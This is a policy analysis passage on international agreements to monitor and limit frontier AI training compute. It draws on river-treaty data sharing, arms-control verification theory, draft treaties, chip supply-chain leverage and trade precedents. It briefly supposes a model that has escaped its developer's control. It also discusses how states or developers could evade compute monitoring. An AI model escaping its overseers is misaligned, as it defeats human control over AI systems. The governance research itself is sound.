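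This is sensible advice, but the evidence does not separate the effect of need from other causes. In the article's main examples, mistrust and conflicting national policies hindered sharing on the Mekong, while limited resources and the protection of national interests hindered it on the Okavango in southern Africa. Better-chosen data might have helped with limited resources, but probably less with mistrust. On the Indus, Pakistan clearly needed India's figures and India stopped sending them anyway, so continued sharing seems to depend on whether the sender has a reason to continue.

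Data sharing can also end when the wider negotiation fails. Turkey and Iraq set up a joint technical committee for the Tigris and Euphrates in 1980, and Syria joined in 1983. Its members shared significant data on river flows, weather and planned projects at 16 meetings, but they could not agree on how to divide the water, and the meetings stopped in 1993. The countries have signed several memoranda since 2009, but Hasan and colleagues still describe their data exchange as very weak.

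Members of formal river organisations sometimes leave or suspend their membership too. In New Security Beat's *Harnessing the Benefits of Water Cooperation in an Increasingly Complex World*, Schmeier, McCracken and Wolf note that Egypt left the Nile Basin Initiative in 2010, Kyrgyzstan froze its membership of the Aral Sea fund in 2016, and Guinea briefly withdrew from the Senegal river organisation in 2023. An AI agreement should therefore include plans for interruptions even if every leading state joins.

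### How specific should an AI data clause be?

A data duty needs content, a frequency and a channel, according to ISSRA's *Implementing the Indus Water Treaty's Data-Exchange Regime*. ISSRA is a Pakistani state think tank with an interest in showing that India broke the treaty, but the three elements are useful for comparing clauses:

| | Indus Waters Treaty | UN Watercourses Convention | What an AI clause might require |
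|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Daily flows at every observation site and withdrawals by every canal | "Readily available" data on the river's condition | Chips and chip-hours at every cluster above a set size, and the training compute of each large run |
| Frequency | Monthly, with up to three months' delay | Regularly | Before a large run begins, then every few days |
| Channel | The two commissioners | Left to the states | A named office in each state, with a second channel for emergencies |

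Limiting the duty to "readily available" data would seriously weaken an AI agreement. River agencies measure flows for their own purposes, but an AI developer could avoid the duty by not keeping detailed logs. An AI clause must therefore require developers to create records as well as share them.

The Indus timetable would also be too slow. If a developer started a 90-day training run on 1 January, the first day's figures could arrive just as the run was ending and still meet the deadline.

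Even a precise clause may depend on a number that one side chooses. The Indus treaty lets India store a limited amount of water, called pondage, at certain hydropower plants. The limit depends partly on a plant's installed capacity and on when India expects it to generate electricity, so an inflated forecast would justify a larger reservoir. In May 2026 the Court of Arbitration ruled that such forecasts must be realistic and match how the plant will operate (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage*, 2026).

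Developers who have to declare a planned run would be similarly tempted to understate its size. Members could require them to justify each forecast and compare it with the final total. This would work less well than for dams, because an oversized reservoir is visible and takes years to build, whereas a developer can extend a training run by running the chips for longer.

### Who should hold the data, and what happens on suspension?

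Under the Indus treaty, each government holds its own figures until it sends them, so it can stop sharing them with a single decision. *Data exchange protocols in shared waters* suggests joint monitoring stations whose readings every country can access. The equivalent for AI would be meters at data centres that send readings directly to a shared body. A government could still disconnect them, but the others would notice immediately rather than months later, when a table failed to arrive.

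States are likely to resist a duty to share data more strongly for compute than for water, because detailed usage data could reveal a company's research or a military project. As a compromise, operators could keep the records and regularly deposit only their hashes, the short codes described earlier, with the shared body, so that inspectors could detect any later changes to the records. Members could not learn from the hashes alone how much training took place.

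A shared archive would also preserve what members already knew. If a state had declared 20,000 chips before suspending its reports, the others could use that number as a baseline. That baseline would go out of date much faster than river records, which engineers can use for decades. The capacity of the largest sites doubles every seven months, so a site that was among the largest when reports stopped and hadn't grown since would have a quarter of the capacity of the largest sites 14 months later.

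India's 2025 suspension took effect immediately, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. An AI agreement could require 90 days' notice, with full reporting until the end, which would be long enough to cover a whole frontier training run on the cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier. A government that ignores a court could also ignore the notice period, but the rule would help in an orderly exit and would make a sudden one a clear violation.

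The agreement should also say which messages continue during a suspension and through which office. Flood warnings are a good precedent, since India sent them through its diplomats when the commission was closed to it. Like flood warnings, a warning about a model that had escaped its developer's control might continue because the sender could present it as humanitarian and might need the other side's help. Neither reason applies to ordinary compute declarations.

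### Data that members use themselves

Governments are more likely to keep producing data they need at home. India has to monitor the Tawi to protect Jammu, so it can warn Pakistan with little extra work. Pakistan needs the Marala readings to manage its own water. Both countries have reason to take these measurements even without the treaty. This is only one case, and humanitarian concern may explain the warnings equally well, but the case fits the argument for starting with data that someone already uses.

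Some compute data would meet this test, such as the chip-hour and electricity records that cloud companies and utilities keep for billing. An agreement based on these records would cost less to run than one that required new measurements, and the records would still exist if reporting stopped and later resumed. But the records would have gaps, especially for developers that own their data centres.

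A state can also stop sharing data that it still collects. India, for example, presumably still measures the rivers whose data it no longer sends to Pakistan. Similarly, an AI operator may need its own usage logs every day, but its government gains little from sending them to a rival except the rival's logs in return. Members would therefore benefit from obtaining each other's chip inventories and the locations of large sites in the agreement's first months, while relations are good, because this information would remain useful for a while if the reports stopped.

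## Can a coalition get absent states to join or to disclose?

A coalition led by the United States and China could probably bring in most other states. A coalition without those two would have some leverage through the chip supply chain, perhaps enough to get limited data from them but probably not enough to make them join. Nobody has tried either approach, so the evidence comes from draft agreements, arms control theory and older treaties that restricted trade with outsiders.

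### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

A state that intends to obey a limit can still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states seldom agree to limit arms when both would gain from keeping the same balance of power at a lower cost. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. Inspections can also put the state at risk, since inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned weapons may learn how to attack it.

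Coe and Vaynman describe the problem with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another tries to detect it. If the second state relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

This leaves out a small discount for delay. λ is the chance that the secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or an arms race, G is what the cheating state gains by becoming armed, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward that the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

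Suppose S is 10, λ is 10% and k is 1. If G is 40, the deal can hold as long as the other state detects at least 22% of attempts. If G is 100, it has to detect at least 89%. A government that expects a lasting lead from one secret training run has a very large G, so its rivals would need to catch nearly every attempt, which they cannot do with satellites and trade records.

Inspections raise τ, but they add a second condition. What the inspectors learn must not give their government a military advantage so large that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both conditions.

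Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not to hide weapons. Between the world wars, Britain feared inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

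AI training fits this pattern awkwardly. Outsiders can count large data centres about as easily as battleships, but they cannot see what the chips inside are doing. The theory therefore suggests that rivals would agree on how many sites each may have, and where, long before they agreed to show each other their workloads.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It calls counting and capping AI like a weapon a "category error", because countries are competing over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a fair objection to a treaty on AI in general, but it is weaker against compute thresholds, which measure one of those inputs, and chips are easier to count than most of the others. However, the same chips serve hospitals, banks and armies, so a government gives up much more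 by restricting them than by scrapping missiles.

### Separating the answer from the secret

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this theory to AI. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both countries could keep training, and each would get a warning of what the other is about to build.

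This is much less than a ban, but Daley thinks even this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that expects its lead to become permanent would be giving away its advantage by agreeing. Trump's reluctance in September to open up while the United States is ahead suggests that the American government sees it this way, at least for now.

Where both sides do want warning, Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. The rival's domestic critics then demand more access, and the fear of espionage grows. Better AI makes this harder to manage because an analyst might use it to work out from routine compliance reports how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially after combining the reports with satellite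 images and job advertisements. The reports also stay on file, so future systems may extract more from them than today's can. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already warned that technologies such as small satellites and AI can make arms control harder when the information they collect is also useful for gaining a military advantage.

Even with better instruments, governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement could show whether three or seven was the right number. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

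Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that a monitoring channel should separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For example, a sealed device in a data centre might report each week only whether any training run had passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if inspectors may ask questions without limit. If they could choose a new threshold each time, seven questions could place a run's total in one of 128 ranges. An agreement would therefore have to fix both the question and how often inspectors may ask it. Daley wants a technical body to test for such leaks, including those that appear only when someone combines the answers with other data.

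Researchers have reduced such leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but Daley cautions that this does not prove a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. He recommends that the two countries begin joint tests before their negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty, though an AI agreement would need results much sooner. Filterability could reassure a state that refuses inspections because it fears spies, but it would not sway one that refuses because it wants to win.

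### Two draft agreements

Two detailed proposals are meant to bring in reluctant states. Both aim to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely. One starts with the middle powers and the other with the United States and China.

The middle-power agreement, proposed in late 2025 by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The wealthy middle powers could easily meet the GDP condition, since the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea produce more than a quarter of the world's output. But they have only about 9% of its people, so the coalition would need members with roughly 900 million more. India alone has enough people to fill that gap. Without India, the coalition could turn to Indonesia, Pakistan,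 Nigeria and Brazil, but three of those four have signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

Neither condition mentions chips, so the coalition could start without the Netherlands or Taiwan, even though it would depend on them for most of its leverage. A threshold based on members' shares of chipmaking equipment, chip fabrication and memory would be a better sign that the coalition was ready to act.

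Once the agreement took effect, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. States that continued dangerous research outside a verification system would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would agree on the red lines beforehand and impose each penalty together, so that the target could not easily retaliate against just one of them. Conjecture and ControlAI hope that states would lose more by staying out as the coalition grew, until each superpower worried that its rival would join first.

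The plan also has a self-defence clause. Conjecture and ControlAI write that the coalition would recognise exceptionally dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. In extreme cases, members could then claim a right to act in self-defence before any attack.

Conjecture and ControlAI leave the details of verification to other texts, such as the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI. Under that draft, the United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its executive council. It has three levels of control:

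| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The ban would prohibit new training runs well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using both models but couldn't train new ones on that scale. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule but would struggle to break the ban, at least until algorithms improved.

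MIRI argues in a separate article that the treaty can work without worldwide membership because outside states would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions if necessary. States without large numbers of advanced chips could not complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time, and their existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. Members could offer supervised computing clusters to states that join and ban imports of AI services from those that refuse. A rule against assistance would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad, so a researcher from a member state could not lawfully do banned research anywhere.

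MIRI's argument is fairly convincing for small outsiders, but MIRI assumes that the United States and China have both joined. It calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

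Outsiders would also burden the members even if they never trained a dangerous model. Members would have to monitor them, and MIRI expects this to be most expensive at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. Researchers might move abroad, and less regulated foreign companies could undercut those in member states. MIRI wants the large economies to carry most of the early costs so that smaller countries can join later at lower cost, but a coalition of middle powers could not plan on that arrangement.

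In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) expects the United States and China to bring their allies with them. He warns that this will become harder if AI development spreads to more countries or fewer states align themselves with either power. Diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse verification, but the whole system could fail if those states held enough untracked chips.

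### Who controls the chip supply?

MIRI's article identifies four narrow points in the supply chain:

| Step | Main suppliers | Could middle powers withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | American companies, mostly Nvidia | No |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan | Only if Taiwan took part |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the smallest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands | Yes |
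| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Mostly |

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could in principle stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips. Cutting off deliveries to the United States would badly hurt American companies by preventing them from expanding, but it would not stop them from training, because the country already has most of the world's AI compute. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 alone could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under 40 minutes. If a tenth of existing chips failed each year, about two-thirds would still work after four years.

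The United States and its suppliers also depend on each other. ASML's EUV machines use light sources made in San Diego, so the American government could probably disrupt their production in return. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all rely on American military support, which is worth more to them than any single export.

Governments have already used much of the leverage a coalition would have over China. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, so a coalition cannot threaten to stop the sales. It could offer to allow them in exchange for inspections, but China could then use the machines to become independent of its suppliers. The main things a coalition could still withhold are memory, materials, and spare parts and servicing for the older machines Chinese factories already own.

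This leverage is also shrinking as Chinese factories make more of the country's chips. Epoch AI's forecast for usable memory implies that Nvidia's lead over Huawei will shrink by a factor of about 2.6 a year. At that pace, the lead would disappear in 2030 or 2031. Such a smooth trend is unlikely, and memory is only one of several bottlenecks. Even so, a coalition that spent five years negotiating would probably have much less leverage by the end.

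Barnett recommends allowing chipmaking equipment only into countries that are likely to accept verification later. This would keep the supply chain narrow, which makes chips easier to track and withhold. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that middle powers with industrial strengths could gain leverage by dominating one segment of the supply chain, such as advanced components. That is sensible industrial policy, but building such a position may take many years, and customers will look for alternatives as soon as the country threatens to use its leverage.

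### How trade rules brought outsiders into older agreements

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members from the beginning, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also had to ban certain products containing the chemicals and discourage the export of technology for making the chemicals.

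In an exception especially relevant to AI, a non-member could keep trading if a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the limits and had submitted data to show this. A treaty committee evaluated these submissions. A state that complied could therefore keep its access by disclosing information instead of joining.

Brack, who studied the Montreal Protocol's trade provisions, reports that the negotiators later disagreed about whether the provisions were mainly meant to attract members or to stop factories from moving to countries without limits. The treaty also offered rewards. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes the extra time that developing countries received to phase out the chemicals and the fund that helped them do it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to create the fund. The trade rules probably helped,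 but countries faced the penalties and rewards together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Regional fisheries bodies have used trade in a similar way. In the early 1990s the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas began requiring bluefin tuna imports to carry a document in which the vessel's flag state confirmed the catch. The requirement applied to non-members too, so the commission learned about catches that nobody had reported to it. In 1996 it told its members to stop importing bluefin from Panama, Honduras and Belize, whose vessels were undermining its catch limits. Panama joined the commission in 1998 and Honduras in 2001. The bans worked better on governments than on shipowners, because some owners registered their vessels in other countries.

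The European Union later showed that a large buyer can do this alone. Since 2010 it has required catch certificates for fish imported from any country, and it can ban fish from countries that fail to control their fleets. The EU formally warned Thailand in 2015 and withdrew the warning in 2019, after Thailand had tightened its fisheries laws and vessel monitoring.

These measures had advantages that an AI coalition might lack. The United States and the European countries that made and bought most of the ozone-destroying chemicals were members from the start, and Japan, the largest buyer of bluefin, was a member of the tuna commission. Most of the targeted countries needed the trade more than the members did. An AI agreement without the United States and China would be more like an ozone treaty without the main chemical producers.

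Customs officers could also stop a shipment of fish or refrigerators at the border. AI services reach customers over the internet, so import bans on them would be much harder to enforce. The ozone negotiators faced a related problem with products made using ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer containing them. The treaty asked members to determine whether restricting imports of these products was feasible, and in 1993 they decided it was not.

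Chips resemble tuna much more than AI services do. A coalition could require buyers of advanced chips, memory or chipmaking machines to document where they will install them and how large the cluster will be. This disclosure would be a much smaller demand on outside states than a limit on training. No existing AI agreement contains such a rule, and buyers could still lie on the forms. But the United States might tolerate this paperwork even though it would not accept the same requirement as a condition of joining a treaty.

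### Retaliation, defection and delay

The middle-power plan would set its members against both superpowers. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises it as an honest account of what it would take to influence frontier development from outside, but argues that no politically diverse group of countries would accept it. Members could not back down gradually, and any that defected could expect a large reward. He calls using the chip supply as leverage "economically suicidal", although he thinks desperate governments might try it.

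Imposing penalties together offers coalition members limited protection against this, because the American government could still deal with them one at a time, perhaps imposing tariffs on one and offering another a security guarantee. A coalition ban on selling EUV machines would be fragile. One company makes them all, so the coalition needs only the Dutch government's consent to withhold them, but the United States could end the ban by changing that government's mind.

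Supporters of the plan acknowledge that its first version did not address bilateral pressure. They suggest heavy penalties for members that defect, but these might also discourage countries from joining. Their better answer is that the coalition would form only if its leaders were convinced that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival or independence, whichever superpower built it, and such leaders would be hard to buy off. Few governments today seem convinced of that threat.

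The European Union's rules for AI models are a milder test of the same leverage, since they use market access to obtain compute figures from foreign companies. Leicht reasonably doubts that the Commission could enforce them once they became a serious burden, because developers would ask the American government for help. But companies may well accept a reporting duty that costs little and protects their European sales. This is another reason to ask for data before asking for limits.

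Middle powers might also prefer to use their leverage for something else. Forethought, a research organisation, advises them to support the United States against China and demand reliable access to frontier AI in return. If the United States refused, Forethought says, they should be willing to sell chips and equipment to China. They might later ask for a pause in AI development if the United States seemed about to dominate the world.

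This plan conflicts with the middle-power agreement in two ways. The agreement would restrict the AI services that Forethought wants member countries to secure, and those countries would have to explain to their own companies why they were giving up American models. Selling equipment to China would also remove the coalition's remaining leverage there. A country can use its position in the chip supply to bargain for access or for verification, but demanding more of one is likely to get it less of the other.

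Sanctions may also fail if time is short, because leaders who believed that superintelligence was two to five years away might accept enormous economic losses to get there first. Supporters of the middle-power plan reply that sanctions could at least slow the superpowers down while the coalition prepared stronger measures. That is possible, but treaties are slow, as the Council of Europe's far milder convention shows.

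A coalition could also make matters worse by announcing its intentions early. Barnett notes that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips to keep some computing power unmonitored. If the coalition threatened to cut off supplies in three years, the United States and China would have three years to buy chips. The coalition might do better to introduce its record-keeping rules first, without threatening a cutoff, so that any chips stockpiled afterwards would at least be recorded.

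Scher and colleagues also favour starting gradually, with transparency and confidence-building before any ban. Barnett suggests that the United States and China begin by exchanging the locations of their major data centres and updates on what their unreleased models can do. Like Shavit, he sees the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive monitoring, but he thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept such monitoring for AI unless they come to see it as necessary to avoid a catastrophic race.

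### The risk of conflict

The MIRI draft, like the middle-power plan, allows for force as a last resort. MIRI summarises the relevant article as acknowledging a right to "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities that are developing superintelligence. Article XII of a related draft treaty from September 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further by citing the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and adding that self-defence may require action before an attack. However, the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

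MIRI argues that the agreement would make war less likely. Even without an agreement, governments that took the danger seriously might attack a rival's project. The agreement would give them inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly procedure for leaving. A departing state would have 12 months to help dismantle its ability to build superintelligence, and it could still face action afterwards if it resumed the race.

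This reasoning is more plausible when the United States and China are enforcing the rules against a smaller state. Middle powers that attacked an American or Chinese data centre would risk war with a nuclear power, so neither superpower would have much reason to believe a threat to do so. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage in Iran as examples of how the world can respond to dangerous weapons programmes. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and both countries are far weaker than the states that lead in AI.

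The threat of force could also make disclosure less likely. Coe and Vaynman say inspectors might gather information for planning limited strikes, among other things. If an agreement reserved the right to attack data centres, a list of their locations would also be a list of targets. This matters mainly for smaller and military sites, where the coalition has no other good source, since satellites can find the largest sites anyway. A coalition that wants an outside state to declare those smaller and military sites should keep the threat of force out of the same agreement.

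## Is an agreement without the leading AI states better than none?

An agreement without the United States and China is probably better than none, as long as its members use it to share data and practise inspections. It could do harm if governments treated it as proof that frontier training was under control. Supporters mainly value what members could build before the leading states are ready to join. Opponents doubt that those states will ever join, and many think only a deal between the two would matter.

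### Building the tools early

Verification tools take years to develop, and the chance to reach a broad agreement might be brief. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become feasible only in a crisis. Harack and colleagues estimated that states need about five years of serious effort before they can verify compliance with rules on data centres. If work started only after a crisis in 2030, the tools would be ready around 2035, whereas a coalition that started in 2027 could have them by around 2032.

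Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, doubt whether the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the risks, but they still want the United States to speed up work on verification and keep its diplomatic options open. A working verification system might also win over sceptical governments. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states may trust a condition more if it has already worked in an earlier agreement.

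The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. It has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Even so, a commission in Vienna runs about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and its network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But the United States and China signed the treaty, host stations and help pay for the system. An AI coalition that left them out would not have their money or monitoring sites on their territory.

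Members would have suitable data centres in which to practise verification. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven large AI data centres, which the Commission calls gigafactories. Members could require meters and secure logs as a condition of public funding, which would be easier than adding them after the centres are built.

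They could also try out equipment that leaves inspectors with less to check. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal for inference-only chips, which run finished models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The researchers who proposed the chips want a ten-year pause on new frontier models, but a coalition could use them for a smaller purpose. If a data centre served its customers on inference-only chips, inspectors would need to account only for its other chips.

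### What could a coalition borrow from the staged plan?

Scher and colleagues describe one way an agreement could grow in stages. They call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and it begins with the United States and China:

| Stage | Main steps | Could middle powers do this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track chips, make limited declarations, begin research on verification | Yes, for their own territory |
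| 2 | Exchange confidential yearly reports on major AI systems and data centres; give notice of large training runs | Yes, for their own territory |
| 3 | Negotiate a ban on training above a threshold and test ways to check it | They could test the checks, but a ban would miss most frontier training |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect | No |

Two further stages cover research on safe superintelligence and its eventual use. In the second stage, other countries could also voluntarily report figures in a standard format. Middle powers could develop that format first, and the two leading states might later adopt it instead of negotiating a new one.

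Writing about the United States and China, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. A few middle powers that had already audited their own data centres could show the two governments what such an audit involves and what it is likely to miss.

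### Closing members' territory to secret runs

Even a small coalition can make it harder for outsiders to train in secret on its members' territory by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. If a tenth of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad were in member states, that share would equal the computing power of the 100,000-H100 cluster in the earlier examples.

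Starting early also helps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if the world powers began tracking every AI chip immediately, a secret data centre would become much less likely. It also raises the idea of an international ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Middle powers could adopt both measures at home, though they would learn nothing about chips that never enter their territory.

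States outside the agreement might find such records useful. The US government would probably like to know which Chinese companies rent large clusters in South-East Asia, and the Chinese government may have similar questions about American companies in Europe. If members gave both governments the same summary, each would have a reason to attend meetings. Members would have to stay neutral, because neither government would cooperate with a body that seemed to spy for the other.

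### Rules for the countries that train least

The obvious objection is that a limit on training would hold back countries that are already behind and leave the leaders unrestricted. According to South Korean government figures that Brookings cites, American developers produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight.

Chatham House observes that middle powers have become less willing to support strict governance because they worry about access to frontier technology. Leicht wants AI safety advocates in these countries to focus on national interests instead of global governance.

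An agreement without the leading AI states would do best to ask members for data first and leave limits until later. A reporting rule can also serve a government's own interest in knowing who uses large clusters on its territory. Some of those clusters will be large enough to matter. Japan's Noetra project, a consortium developing AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Rubin chips are much faster than H100s, but even at H100 speed the cluster could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten and a half days at 40% utilisation. Inspectors could learn a lot from a site like that, even though most frontier training would still take place elsewhere.

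### Would training move abroad?

Climate policy offers some evidence on what happens when only some countries accept limits. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most industrialised countries accepted emissions targets, but developing countries did not and the United States never ratified it. The economists Aichele and Felbermayr studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012). Countries that care about climate are more likely to accept targets, which could distort a simple comparison, so they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit to Kyoto.

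They found that the targets cut emissions inside the committed countries by about 7%, but that these countries' total carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods, did not fall. Their second study, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), found that the targets raised the carbon content of committed countries' imports from countries without targets by about 8%, so some of the pollution had in effect moved abroad.

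Climate rules do not always push production abroad. Branger, Quirion and Chevallier (2016) studied cement and steel under the European Union's carbon market and found no sign that higher carbon prices had increased net imports in the short run. Factories received many of their permits free, so they had less reason to move. Whether factories move therefore seems to depend heavily on how much a rule costs them.

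Nobody seems to have measured how AI training responds to such rules, but a rough calculation suggests that a reporting duty would cost too little to drive much training away. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s uses 216 million chip-hours, which would cost $432 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. If the declaration and audit cost $1 million, the developer would save less than 0.25% by moving the run elsewhere. Still, training is easier to move than a steelworks, and a developer that wanted secrecy might leave anyway. A ban would give every frontier developer a strong reason to leave.

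Investors in new data centres might react more strongly than developers with a training run to finish, because they commit money for years and may fear that a reporting duty will turn into a limit. Members could reassure them by promising a long notice period before any stricter rule, although a government cannot fully bind its successors.

### Could unchecked reports make things worse?

Unchecked reports are dangerous mainly when officials give them too much weight. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a member is hiding a large training run. An honest government will report that it has no such run, and a cheating government will usually report the same, say 95% of the time. After reading a clean report, the officials should still see a chance of about 19% that the member is hiding a run:

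0.2 × 0.95 ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 0.19

If inspectors who would detect half of all hidden runs then visit and find nothing, the chance of a hidden run falls to about 11%. It falls to just over 2% if they would detect 90%. The report by itself barely changes that chance, but a minister could easily present it as good news. A spotless record among the members would also provide no evidence about how the roughly 82% of AI compute in the United States and China is used.

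Supporters can fairly answer that a false report is more useful than no report, because a whistleblower can later contradict it. To make lying harder, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests having five or more employees from different divisions of a company regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no banned research. A coalition could ask for the same signatures on a compute declaration. A manager who wanted to falsify it would then have to mislead or recruit several people, any of whom might talk.

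### Rival blocs and the US–China talks

A new body could deepen the division between America's partners and China's. Japan, South Korea and the European Union already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply-chain initiative with 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter telling partner governments that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". China's WAICO was the immediate target, but the wording could also cover a middle-power agreement. Reuters, which reported the letter in August 2026, could not establish whether the department would send it.

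Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, so the division was incomplete. A narrow technical agreement might avoid some of the pressure by allowing membership in both blocs and accepting reports in the same format from every bloc. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes going further by giving a UN-linked body the authority to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems, so that its legitimacy would not depend on one coalition. A UN body would be open to more countries but would probably take longer to set up.

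Working through the UN already has some support. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that more than 30 countries backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway in September 2026, which called for human control of AI and for exploring whether the world needs a new institution. These countries might be a natural starting group, though endorsing a declaration is much easier than opening a data centre to inspectors.

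Others think governments should put their effort into a US–China arrangement. The essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that the two states must each decide not to build superintelligence before a wider agreement can assure each party that the others are complying. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If they are right, middle-power diplomats might do more good by urging both governments to talk than by setting up a body that neither belongs to.

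The two efforts compete less than this suggests. Engineers testing meters in Japan don't hinder American or Chinese negotiators, who may later want those meters. The efforts compete mainly for political favours, since a government that asks the United States to tolerate a new agreement may have less influence left to ask it for restraint. This is a good reason to keep the agreement small and avoid presenting it as a challenge to either superpower.

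Middle powers may also be useful as go-betweens. After the military AI summit in Spain, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* concluded that this role had become harder but was still essential. But neither superpower signed the summit's declaration, so the superpowers may not use even a good forum.

### Will the leading states ever join?

Much of the disagreement depends on this question. The US government is unlikely to join soon. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and only the president can ratify it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin notes that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections, but that Trump strongly opposes binding AI rules. He also reports that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. The next president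 takes office in January 2029, so an agreement starting in 2027 might have to last at least two years before the United States seriously considered joining.

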